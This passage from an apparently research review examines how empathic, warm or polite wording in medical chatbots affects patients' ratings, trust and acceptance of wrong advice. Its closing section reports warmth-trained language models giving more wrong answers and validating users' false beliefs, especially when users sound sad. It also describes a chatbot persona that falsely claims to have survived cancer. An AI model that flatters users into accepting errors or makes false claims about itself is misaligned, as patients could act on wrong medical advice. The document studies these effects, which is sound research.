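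Richter and colleagues' review found a pooled SMD of 1.02 from four studies, but it adds little independent support for the main finding because three of the four are also in Howcroft and colleagues' analysis. The fourth compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists and found almost identical empathy scores, 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5. In excerpts from longer consultations, where patient and doctor had written back and forth, ChatGPT's replies seemed less empathic than the doctors'. Nearly all the other comparisons used a single question and answer, so they could not test whether a chatbot would miss emotional cues from earlier messages.

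Results for satisfaction are mixed. In one study, lay readers were more satisfied with AI replies (3.96 out of 5) than with physicians' replies (3.05). The patients with multiple sclerosis were equally satisfied with both, although they rated ChatGPT as more empathic. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but the evaluators preferred the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%, and rated the physicians' advice slightly more useful.

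There is almost no evidence on trust. None of the ten studies in Richter and colleagues' review asked patients whether they trusted what they had read. The abstract counts two studies of "trust perceptions", but one asked physicians whether the advice was safe and the other looked at whether clinicians would use a draft.

### The wording that earns high ratings

Length helps a reply seem empathic. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as more empathic than those of surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers had no significant advantage. Readers may take a long reply as a sign of effort, even though a chatbot can produce one almost effortlessly.

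For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues took 100 questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth website, put them to two chatbots in May 2025 and classified the emotion in each sentence of the replies.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
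| Replies with no emotion beyond neutral | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Replies with compassion as the second most common category | 57% | 80% | 51% |
| Replies with fear as the second most common category | 10% | 11% | 33% |

Most sentences from all three were neutral statements of fact. The chatbots did not devote a reliably larger share of their replies to compassion, but they expressed it differently. A physician might write "I understand your concern", while a chatbot wrote "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated". The second sentence names a feeling, so it sounds like a response to this particular patient. The chatbots also tended to open by acknowledging the patient's situation and close with another emotional appeal.

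Burns and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the replies, so their study can't show which features readers liked. They also deleted stock greetings such as "Hello, Welcome back" from the physicians' replies, which removed a little human warmth. Reading level is a more practical concern, because American guidelines recommend a sixth- or eighth-grade level for patient materials and all three sets of replies exceeded it. A Gemini reply was over four times as long as a physician's and two grade levels harder to read, so a patient with limited literacy could find it caring but miss the instruction.

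Length doesn't fully explain the gap, because chatbots also outscore people who write at least as much. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), people with a background in psychology wrote replies averaging 234 words to 101 Reddit posts seeking emotional support. Replies from three language models averaged between 147 and 234 words, depending on the model. Readers rated the human replies 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20, an SMD of about 0.4. This is about half the average that Howcroft and colleagues found, possibly because these human writers had more time and relevant training.

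The researchers then labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice, and looked for recurring sequences. A single template matched 83–90% of the models' replies but only 40% of the human ones. On 1,000 new posts, it matched 60–83% of replies by newer models and 6% of replies by Reddit users. The template allows some repetition and variation in order. A message about a missed tablet that followed the template might look like this.

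| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression (optional) | I'm sorry this has been worrying you. |
| Paraphrasing | You missed this morning's tablet and aren't sure what to do. |
| Validation | It makes sense to check. |
| Advice and information | Take it as soon as you remember. If the next one is nearly due, skip the missed one. Do not take two at once. |
| Empowerment | Asking shows that you take your treatment seriously. |
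| More advice | An alarm on your phone may help tomorrow. |

Only the fourth row contains the instruction. The first row is the most likely source of false warmth because it claims a feeling, and the fifth could sound condescending to an adult who has managed their own medicines for 30 years. People also did things that the models rarely or never did. In the second sample, 68% of the Reddit users described a similar experience of their own, which software can't do honestly. Models also rarely asked questions, which clinicians often need to do.

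Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that readers may not notice the template at first but will after several conversations. They didn't test this, but it matters for an assistant that writes every day, because validation that pleases a rater who sees it once could irritate a patient who sees it repeatedly.

Small word choices also matter. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026), 275 Australians compared two short summaries of the same consultation about a woman with dementia, one from GPT-4 and one from a family doctor. About 62% found the AI summary more empathetic or patient-centred, and 71% would rather receive it. Participants noticed that the AI summary used people's names and said the woman "has" dementia, where the doctor had written "suffers from". Both choices show respect rather than sympathy, and a hospital could easily teach them to its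 doctors.

The study used only one pair of summaries, so the result may reflect that doctor's prose more than doctors' writing in general. Participants were poor at recognising AI writing, as only 54% correctly picked the AI summary, which is consistent with guessing. Some identified AI by its supposed emotional flatness, the opposite of how participants had rated it.

### Telling readers that AI wrote it

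Researchers can label any message as written by a person or a machine, so they can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of believing a machine wrote it.

Early results suggested that people respond clearly less favourably to replies they believe came from AI. Reis and colleagues (2024) attributed medical advice to a physician, an AI chatbot or a physician working with AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that people in that study were less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI had helped at all. Rubin and colleagues (2025) asked participants to describe an emotional experience, then labelled the reply as human or AI regardless of its true source. Participants found the same kind of reply less empathic when it was labelled as AI. Those who could have had an AI reply immediately were also willing to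 wait significantly longer for a human one, which is stronger evidence than a rating because they had to give up time.

Festor and colleagues mostly did not find the same penalty in advice about relationships, though they had expected to. In their first experiment, 641 people rated texts written by people and by GPT-4, which were labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. They rated overall quality and three components of empathy: recognising what someone feels (cognitive), sharing the feeling (emotional) and wanting to help (motivational). The label had no significant effect on any of these ratings. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

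| | Human text, labelled human | AI text, labelled human | AI text, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

The first and last columns show the relevant comparison for an assistant that is open about being software. With honest labels, the AI texts kept about half or more of their lead on quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, and fell a little further behind on emotional empathy. "No significant effect" may understate the label's influence, because Festor and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of 1%, and both kinds of text scored lower on all four measures with an AI label than with a human one.

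Nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall their instructions, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people and put the label on every page. This time the label had a significant effect on ratings of overall quality (3.60 with an AI label, 3.91 with a human one) and emotional empathy (3.08 and 3.41). Each difference was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The actual source affected quality ratings about twice as much, with AI replies rated higher.

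Rubin and colleagues may have found a clearer penalty partly because their participants received replies about their own lives, whereas those in Festor and colleagues' experiments rated advice to someone else about a break-up. Festor and colleagues also chose the texts that had seemed most human in an earlier study, which may have made the AI label easier to forget. If being the recipient explains the difference, patients could mind an AI label more than Festor and colleagues' ratings suggest.

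*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports the largest of these label experiments on medical advice. In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read fictional exchanges in which someone asked for advice about matters such as cholesterol or chest discomfort. The adviser was a human nurse, an "AI nurse" built for health care or ChatGPT.

| | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT | Approximate gap between the human and AI nurse, in standard deviations |
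|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 | 0.5 |
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Whether the patient should take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 | 0.2 |

The label had the most effect on what people thought of the adviser and the least on whether they thought the patient should act. Software described as a specialised nurse was rated no better than software described as ChatGPT. The advice itself had more influence than the label on whether people thought the patient should act. Participants gave 3.40 to advice that matched common sense and 3.12 to advice that was accurate but surprising, and the gap was larger for chest pain. When a correct recommendation is unexpected, a sentence explaining the reason may therefore help more than giving the assistant a more human-sounding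 name.

People who were sceptical of medicine, for instance because they thought they understood their health better than most doctors, reacted differently from the average participant. They saw the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less benevolent, than other people did. The correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13), but an AI label may put off some patients while slightly reassuring others.

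### Whether the label makes warmth less sincere

An AI label could reduce perceived warmth because readers take it as a sign of coldness or because they stop treating the words as evidence either way. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, designed a test to tell these apart. Participants imagined a message from a friend, with or without a note that AI had helped to write it. They then rated how likely a warm person, and a cold person, would be to communicate that way. The researchers turned the two ratings into a score:

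evidence of warmth = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

If an apology gets 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 0.8. A score of 0.5 means that readers can't tell from the message whether the sender is warm or cold. The AI note lowered the scores for apologies and raised those for messages of blame, bringing both closer to 0.5. In a second study, the note made people who sent thanks or apologies seem less warm, but not people who bragged or blamed.

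The AI label therefore seems to make a message weaker evidence about its sender. A doctor should get less credit for kind phrases in an AI-labelled note than for the same phrases written unaided, and less blame if the note is curt. This supports the prediction that people partly excuse bluntness in a machine, though the studies concerned friends, not clinicians.

The closest measures to sincerity in the larger experiments are emotional empathy and benevolence. The AI label lowered emotional empathy by about a quarter of a standard deviation in Festor and colleagues' second experiment, and benevolence by about half a standard deviation in Landrum and colleagues'. A fair guess is that disclosure lowers an assistant's perceived sincerity by an amount in that range. This is smaller than the average advantage of 0.87 in blinded comparisons, but the two figures come from different texts and raters,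 so one can't safely be subtracted from the other. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of emotional-support chats in which the advantage of AI-assisted replies disappeared once users learned about the AI.

People may discount AI warmth once they know it comes from AI. Their willingness to wait for a human fits this interpretation best, as does the consistent drop in ratings. Alternatively, people may value the warmth while regarding it as simulated. Richter and colleagues describe four experiments in which participants found AI messages more compassionate than those of expert counsellors, even when they knew AI had written them. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 42% said that suspecting AI authorship would lower their trust in a summary, yet most of those who correctly identified the AI summary still thought it was the more empathetic one.

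Interviews suggest how people can doubt that a chatbot cares about them and still value its replies. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) asked 21 American chatbot users what empathy from AI meant to them. Most thought that a chatbot can't share their feelings or care about them, but they valued its help and its detailed understanding of their situation, and told it more sensitive things as a result. The study only included people who had felt empathy from a chatbot before, so it leaves out those who find such replies repellent.

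The two interpretations are compatible if readers discount some parts of empathy more than others. An AI label mainly makes patients doubt that the writer shares their feelings. It casts much less doubt on whether the reply describes their problem correctly, because they can check that against their own question. Disclosure should therefore lower ratings of "You missed this morning's tablet and aren't sure whether to take it now" less than ratings of "I was so worried". For routine messages, it is reasonable to favor restating the patient's problem over claiming to share their feelings. This may fail for news such as a cancer diagnosis, when having someone who cares may matter more to the patient than an accurate paraphrase.

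### From an empathy rating to following advice

None of these ratings shows that a patient will follow the advice. The proxy raters had no treatment to follow themselves, and the studies in the two reviews compared replies without tracking what patients did afterwards. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, the question about taking the advice concerned a fictional patient. Recommending a change of diet to a stranger is easier than changing your own, and even when people's own intentions change, their behaviour tends to change less.

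Under generous assumptions, an assistant's replies would raise adherence from 50% to roughly 57%. This assumes that the replies improve communication by the full 0.87 standard deviations and that all of Zolnierek and DiMatteo's correlation of 0.19 between communication and adherence is causal, which gives a rise of 0.87 × 0.19, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Both assumptions are probably too favourable. The ratings cover empathy in a single written reply, while the correlation covers everything physicians do in consultations and is probably only partly causal. In the large British trial of training in empathy and optimism, patients were no better off.

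Empathy is also only one reason to act on a message. The evaluators in the autism study recognised ChatGPT's empathy but still preferred the physicians' answers, which they found more useful. A patient might feel understood by an assistant and still not take a medicine because of its cost or side effects.

It would not always be good if liking a reply led patients to follow it. Making a model warmer can make its answers less accurate, and a reader may not notice. In a German study that Richter and colleagues include, physicians judged a small number of ChatGPT's answers to be potentially harmful, though the human experts had given more harmful advice than ChatGPT. The patients who read ChatGPT's harmful answers couldn't pick them out and rated them as highly useful.

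## Experiments that change a health chatbot's tone

When a chatbot's reply beats a clinician's in a blinded comparison, the two usually differ in length, detail and advice as well as tone. Researchers can isolate the effect of tone by writing one assistant's messages in two or more styles and randomly assigning people to a style. They have run such experiments with health chatbots since at least 2020. Most of the experiments measured trust or intentions, and few tested what happened when the assistant was wrong.

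### Scripted chatbots from 2020 to 2023

An experiment that changes a chatbot's tone works only if people notice the difference. Schachner, Gross and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do in *Deliberative and Paternalistic Interaction Styles for Conversational Agents in Digital Health*, using Robo, a German-language chatbot for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. In its deliberative style, Robo asked many open questions, expressed empathy and invited the patient's opinion. In its paternalistic style, it did little of this and asked more closed questions, such as whether the patient had cut down to ten cigarettes a day.

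Eighty-eight people imagined having COPD and chatted with one of two versions of a chatbot called Robo. They then chose between two descriptions, one in which Robo decided for them and one in which they and Robo decided together. In each group, 37 of 44 people (84%) picked the description that matched their version, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Written words alone can therefore make a chatbot seem controlling.

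Schachner and colleagues didn't ask whether people trusted either version or would follow its advice. They cite studies in which older, less educated and more seriously ill patients preferred paternalistic doctors. Their participants were 31.5 years old on average and mostly had degrees, so their preferences might differ from those of typical COPD patients.

Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023), in *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*, varied a chatbot's register and persona. They gave 71 university students up to 15 minutes to ask it about blood pressure. A researcher in another room secretly sent the replies from a prepared list. The replies were either plain (a US reading grade of 8 or below) or technical (12 or above), and they came from "Dr Sarah", "Nurse Sarah" or "Nursing Student Sarah".

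Neither the language nor the job title had a detectable effect on trust. But only nine students said they didn't trust the chatbot, which left very little variation to explain. The odds ratio for technical language was 0.80, with an interval from 0.17 to 3.58, so a large effect in either direction is possible.

Students who read technical replies were more likely to be among those who learned most (odds ratio 2.73), which counts against recommending plain language. If the test used the same medical terms as the technical replies, that could explain the result. Students are also used to difficult texts, so the result is weak evidence about patients who struggle to read a leaflet.

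In *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023), 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults spent three to five minutes asking a working chatbot their own questions. The researchers controlled what the chatbot could say. For about half of the participants, it added phrases such as "I understand your concern" and "Good question!" and reminded them that the decision to get vaccinated was theirs.

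The reminders had no detectable benefit in this experiment, although reactance theory predicts that such reminders will make people less defensive. Participants rated the chatbot's respect for their autonomy at 2.94 out of 5 with the reminders and 3.05 without them. Their willingness to use and recommend it was 3.15 with the reminders and 3.45 without, a difference that chance could explain.

The phrases did seem to do harm when the chatbot kept failing to understand. If more than about 4% of its answers were "I don't understand", people felt less autonomy with the phrases than without them. At a failure rate of 13%, the difference was 0.4 points. This fits expectancy violation theory, because a chatbot that claims to understand someone's concern leads them to expect it to understand their question.

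However, 152 of the 196 participants never received an "I don't understand" reply, so the finding depends on the other 44. Wrong answers were more common, but they did not detectably change the effect of the phrases. Participants may not have recognised many of them as wrong. Current language models rarely say they don't understand, so the practical risk today may be that they open sympathetically and then answer a different question.

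The added phrases also included both praise and a reminder that readers could choose. "Good that you are aware of this" praises an adult for something ordinary, and exaggerated praise is a feature of elderspeak. Some readers may have found the praise condescending while others welcomed the reminder, and the two reactions would have cancelled out in the average.

### Polite and direct invitations to breast screening

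*A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of politeness in a health chatbot. The US study tested a chatbot meant to help Black women book breast screening. In late 2022, 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 watched an animation of the scripted chatbot's opening messages. In four versions, the chatbot was called Ebony, had a picture of a Black woman and was presented as either a family doctor or a breast cancer survivor. Of these, the direct versions used commands and words such as "now", while the polite versions used "we" and questions that began "Would you like…?" A fifth version gave the facts without a name, a picture or any first-person language.

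| Version | Trust (1–5) | Intention to use it for booking (1–5) | Comments that called it warm, caring or friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 | 15 of 91 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 | 8 of 89 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 | 5 of 87 |
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 | 2 of 109 |

Langevin and colleagues expected the direct style to do better. In an earlier interview study, older Black adults with chronic conditions had preferred a direct chatbot because it seemed more factual and less biased. In the experiment, trust was nearly the same for both styles. Intention was 0.23 points higher for the polite style, a small difference (standardised mean difference of about 0.2) of borderline statistical significance.

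The polite doctor scored highest on both measures and beat the version without a persona. But the tests across all five versions were not significant for either measure, and with this many possible comparisons, one or two will often look significant by chance.

The women rated the polite and direct versions almost the same for both politeness and directness. The experiment therefore can't show that politeness doesn't matter, because the messages may have been too similar to test it. The comments suggest that some women noticed a difference in warmth. About 13% of those who commented on a polite version called it warm, caring or friendly, compared with 7% for the direct versions.

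The persona provoked stronger reactions than the wording did. Many women were pleased to see a Black woman, but 16 commented that the name Ebony was stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive. Eleven of them had seen the doctor, and one suggested that "Dr. Melissa" would have worked just as well. The name had come from a participant in an earlier focus group, and the founder of an organisation for Black breast cancer survivors had chosen the picture. An assistant can seem condescending because of what its name implies about its audience, even if every sentence is respectful. Consulting a few people from that audience may not predict how others will react.

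Several women had a different objection to the survivor persona, which told them that a mammogram had saved its life. They pointed out that software can't have had cancer, and one wrote that this made it feel "a little untrustworthy". Yet average trust was 3.68 for the survivor and 3.71 for the doctor, so the objection hardly affected the scores. Designers should avoid such a claim even if it doesn't lower trust ratings, because it is false.

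### Preferred register in India

People also judge an assistant's register by what they are used to from doctors. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this with 200 adults, from researchers to kitchen staff, on a large campus in Bangalore. Each participant compared pairs of chat transcripts about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. One chatbot recommended treatment based on medical guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other recommended what patients in India often receive, such as antibiotics for the cold or an injection for the headache.

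Among the first 100 participants, 54% chose the second chatbot in at least two of the three cases, which is too close to half to show a preference. Education made a much larger difference, as 64% of people with degrees usually chose the guideline chatbot, compared with only 28% of people whose education had ended by grade 12.

Raghunath and colleagues didn't vary tone, but many participants mentioned it when explaining their choices. They took short, directive language as a sign of competence. One found the guideline chatbot hard to believe because it gave the patient more options than a typical Indian doctor would. Inviting patients to share decisions may therefore not always make an assistant more credible.

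Such explanations need caution because participants also described the overprescribing chatbot as "more empathetic" and "more human", although the two conversations were equivalent apart from the recommended treatment. They seem to have liked the advice first and then perceived its tone as better. If patients complain that an assistant sounds cold or unsure, its designers should check whether they are really objecting to its recommendations.

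Another 100 people read transcripts in which a short explanation came before the guideline treatment. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics are for bacterial infections. With these explanations, 85% of participants usually chose the guideline chatbot, which agrees with Landrum and colleagues' finding on correct but surprising advice. But participants saw the transcripts side by side, so they also learned from the explanation what was wrong with the other chatbot's advice. A patient who consults one assistant wouldn't have that contrast, so the benefit would probably be smaller. A few participants still preferred the brief version because their own doctors have no time to discuss alternatives.

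In Wadhwa and colleagues' study, community health workers in rural Rajasthan had almost the opposite preference. They disliked the official voice, which one compared to an inspection, and preferred the voice of a fellow worker. Their reasons came from their jobs. One had stopped asking questions after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for entering 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. Others said they could ask a friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. But a newer worker who knew few colleagues found it easier to rely on the department's guidelines.

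Neither study shows that Indians prefer a particular register. One group was choosing a treatment for an imaginary patient, and the other was choosing a tool for work. None of these experiments tested the same styles in two countries, so differences between the Belgian, American and Indian results could come from the task, the participants or the wording. The gap between graduates and non-graduates on a single campus is also a reason not to choose one register for a whole country.

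### Whether a pleasant tone produces misplaced trust

The Rajasthan study is especially useful because half the advice was wrong. Besides the peer and official voices, Wadhwa and colleagues tested a neutral voice and one that quoted statistics about other ASHAs (India's community health workers), such as "81% of ASHAs in your block". Comparing the other voices with the neutral one shows which of them changed people's judgement. The table combines routine and harder questions, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

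| Voice | Would follow correct advice | Would follow wrong advice | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.82 |
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 0.29 |
| Statistics about colleagues | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 0.10 |
| Story about a colleague | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | −0.09 |

Workers were much more willing to follow wrong advice in the peer voice than in the official voice, but the voice made little difference when the advice was correct. In interviews, they said that the peer voice felt like a colleague confirming what they already did, so they agreed without thinking, while the official voice made them slow down and compare the answer with their training. One worker accepted the false claim that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't have it later. She had never heard this, but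 the chatbot said that another worker at her health centre had given the same advice.

The workers' explanation may be right, but the official and peer answers also differed in content. One question was about what to do when a family resists a hospital birth. The wrong answer in the official voice was that, according to the guidelines, workers should not insist. A trained worker can check that against what she remembers. The wrong answer in the peer voice was that a colleague had stopped counselling the family, which could easily be true even though it is bad practice. The official voice may therefore have made errors easier to spot without making anyone more careful. Most patients have never learned the guidelines, so the same voice could make wrong advice more convincing to them.

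Yazan and colleagues came closer to isolating tone by having the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers, so both gave the same facts. When the answer was wrong, users of the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (odds ratio 2.05, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.9). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one.

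The estimate was almost as large when the answer was right (odds ratio 1.9), though it fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without affecting their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by similar amounts, the calibrated trust score barely changes, even though people accept more errors.

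Users of the warm chatbot agreed with more wrong answers, but they didn't get detectably fewer questions right. This is probably because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong answers. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from people who would have been wrong anyway. With medicines, replacing one mistake with another can still do harm, because some mistakes are much more dangerous than others. The questions were about general knowledge, such as which animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, and people may be more careful about their own medicines.

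In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered online experiment with 477 people, using a generative AI assistant that spread misinformation. Some participants used a version with many conversational cues, and others used one with few. Those who used the more conversational version trusted it more.

Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Conversational cues made this belief less active, and people who thought less about the assistant's limits as a machine trusted it more. This would partly reconcile the two views of how people respond to software. People have beliefs about machines, but a conversational style can stop them from applying them. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the researchers randomised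 the style but not the belief. Something else about the conversational version might have changed both belief and trust.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the information, using four conditions: no verification feature, a cue about verification, a required check and an optional check. People who acted on the feature found the false information less credible. Those who choose to check may already have doubts, so a required check gives better evidence that checking itself changes minds. We would also need to know how checking affects belief in correct information. If a verification button makes patients doubt everything equally, they will reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

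Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study were free to check the chatbot's answers against other sources. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did, and the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how often they did so. Consulting another AI source predicted better answers across all questions, but opening ordinary websites did not. When the chatbot was wrong, neither kind of checking had a detectable benefit.

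This may be because the researchers picked questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in search results. A patient who searches for a disputed health claim may likewise find the error repeated on several sites. An assistant should therefore send patients to the label or a pharmacist to check a dose, not just suggest that they look it up. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment with medical questions in which web searches reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy, but people who had the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

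Warmth doesn't always increase acceptance. The Belgian chatbot's sympathetic phrases didn't make it more popular, and Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot. In another study they cite, on financial advice, people trusted an extroverted assistant more even though its advice was worse. The experiments suggest a realistic risk that a pleasant tone will lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should, but the size of that risk in medical advice is unknown. They also don't capture the errors that training a model to be warm may add to its answers, because the researchers decided in advance which answers would be wrong.

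### How the results compare with research on clinicians

The table lists the closest experiments for each tone failure. None of these experiments recorded a health behaviour, such as taking a tablet or attending an appointment.

| Failure | Closest comparison | Participants | Trust | Intention or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condescension | A persona that some called patronising, against no persona (Langevin and colleagues) | 494 Black American women | Slightly higher with the persona | No clear difference |
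| Bluntness | Direct against polite messages (Langevin and colleagues) | The same women | No difference | Slightly lower for direct messages, borderline |
| Informality | Warm wording with emojis against neutral wording (Yazan and colleagues) | 199 adults, general knowledge | Not compared | More agreement with wrong answers |
| Informality | Plain against technical language (Biro and colleagues) | 71 students | No detectable difference | Not measured |
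| False warmth | Added empathy, praise and autonomy support (Trzebiński and colleagues) | 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults | Not measured separately | No detectable difference in willingness to use the chatbot |
| False warmth | Many against few conversational cues (Liao and Sundar) | 477 adults | Higher, for false information | Not reported |
| False warmth and informality | A peer's story against a neutral voice (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 61 Indian health workers | Not rated | Far more willing to follow wrong advice |

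The evidence on clinicians and chatbots differs most on condescension. Researchers have studied elderspeak in care for decades, but none of the chatbot experiments used pet names, baby talk or "we" for "you". Langevin and colleagues' polite messages used "we" and "us" only to invite the user to do something together. Without a test of elderspeak in an assistant, the closest evidence comes from older studies of patronising caregivers in written scenes.

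The German video experiment with an unempathic clinician suggests that bluntness would reduce trust somewhat. Langevin and colleagues' direct messages didn't reduce trust, but they weren't blunt in the same sense. They invited women to a screening appointment, which is far less upsetting than a diagnosis of lymphoma, and readers didn't find them less polite. None of these experiments compared considerate and inconsiderate versions of bad news from a chatbot.

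The slight preference for polite invitations doesn't contradict the success of vaccine announcements, because the direct messages included commands and the announcements were statements.

These experiments leave informality largely untested. Emojis appeared only alongside emotional language and enthusiasm, so their separate effect is unknown, and plain language is different from slang. The Belgian and German chatbots used languages with a formal and an informal "you", but neither experiment compared the two. Comparing them would be one of the cleanest tests of register, because a designer can change the pronoun and verb without changing the message's advice, length or warmth.

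The two kinds of research agree more closely on warmth. At the American cancer centre, adding compassion to an introduction that already seemed kind made no difference. Chatbots may likewise already seem warm enough that adding more has no effect. Yazan and colleagues' participants found the neutral version fairly warm, and the extra phrases in the Belgian chatbot brought no measurable gain.

The kind of warmth could also matter. Trzebiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a chatbot seemed less eerie when it said it was sorry about a user's problem, but more eerie when it suggested that it understood the user's feelings. This result complicates the advice to show understanding rather than sympathy. Restating the facts of a problem ("You missed this morning's tablet") is probably safer than telling patients what they feel.

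None of these comparisons includes a measure of behaviour, which limits them all. Langevin and colleagues couldn't observe real bookings, so they asked women whether they would use the chatbot to book a mammogram. If the polite messages do raise intention by 0.2 standard deviations, their effect on screening attendance is likely to be even smaller.

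## Whether training a model to be warm makes its medical answers worse

A company that wants a warmer assistant usually gives the model new instructions or trains it further. This may also change its medical answers, because the same calculation produces both the comforting phrases and the medical facts. In the human writing that models learn from, people who are being kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting each other. Making a model write more kindly might therefore also make it more likely to agree with a mistake.

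Suppose a patient tells an assistant that the past month has been miserable, their blood pressure has been normal since they started tablets, and they think they can stop taking them. The assistant could reply in several ways.

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reassurance only | I'm so sorry this month has been so hard. A whole month of normal readings is wonderful, and it makes sense to want a break from tablets. You know your body best. |
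| Correction only | Keep taking the tablets. They are probably the reason your readings are normal. Talk to your doctor before stopping. |
| Both | I'm sorry this month has been so hard. Please keep taking the tablets, because they are probably the reason your readings are normal. If you'd like to stop, talk to your doctor first. |

The first reply makes no false claim about blood pressure, but a patient could easily take it as permission to stop. The last reply is just as kind and includes the correction, so warmth doesn't require leaving it out. The worry is that a model trained to be warm will still tend to give replies like the first.

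### Retraining five models on warmer replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in the style of a close and supportive friend. They told it to use empathy, validation, "we" and casual language without changing the facts. As a check, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

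The next step was warmth training, which is further training on replies rewritten to sound caring and friendly. It slightly adjusts a model's internal values to make similar replies more likely. The five models were Llama-8B (8B means eight billion adjustable values), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. After two passes through the data, the models gave replies that human raters found warmer than before. As in some of the chatbot experiments, the replies became both warmer and more informal.

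The researchers asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions. The warm versions made more errors on all four question sets.

| Question set | What it covers | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

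Training models to be warm raised their error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and question sets. On medical questions, it led to about one extra wrong answer in every 12. Ibrahim and colleagues reworded these questions to sound like someone asking about a relative, and the models answered in their own words. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models correctly call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Patients may not notice such errors, since a warm tone can also make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

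GPT-4o graded the answers under lenient instructions. According to an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an answer counted as wrong only if it matched the incorrect answer or directly contradicted the correct one. The test could therefore have missed some replies that left out a correction, such as the reassurance-only reply about blood pressure.

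### Sadness, false beliefs and the range of 10 to 30 points

Patients often mention their feelings along with their question, so Ibrahim and colleagues added sentences such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to the questions. When users expressed sadness, the gap in errors between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

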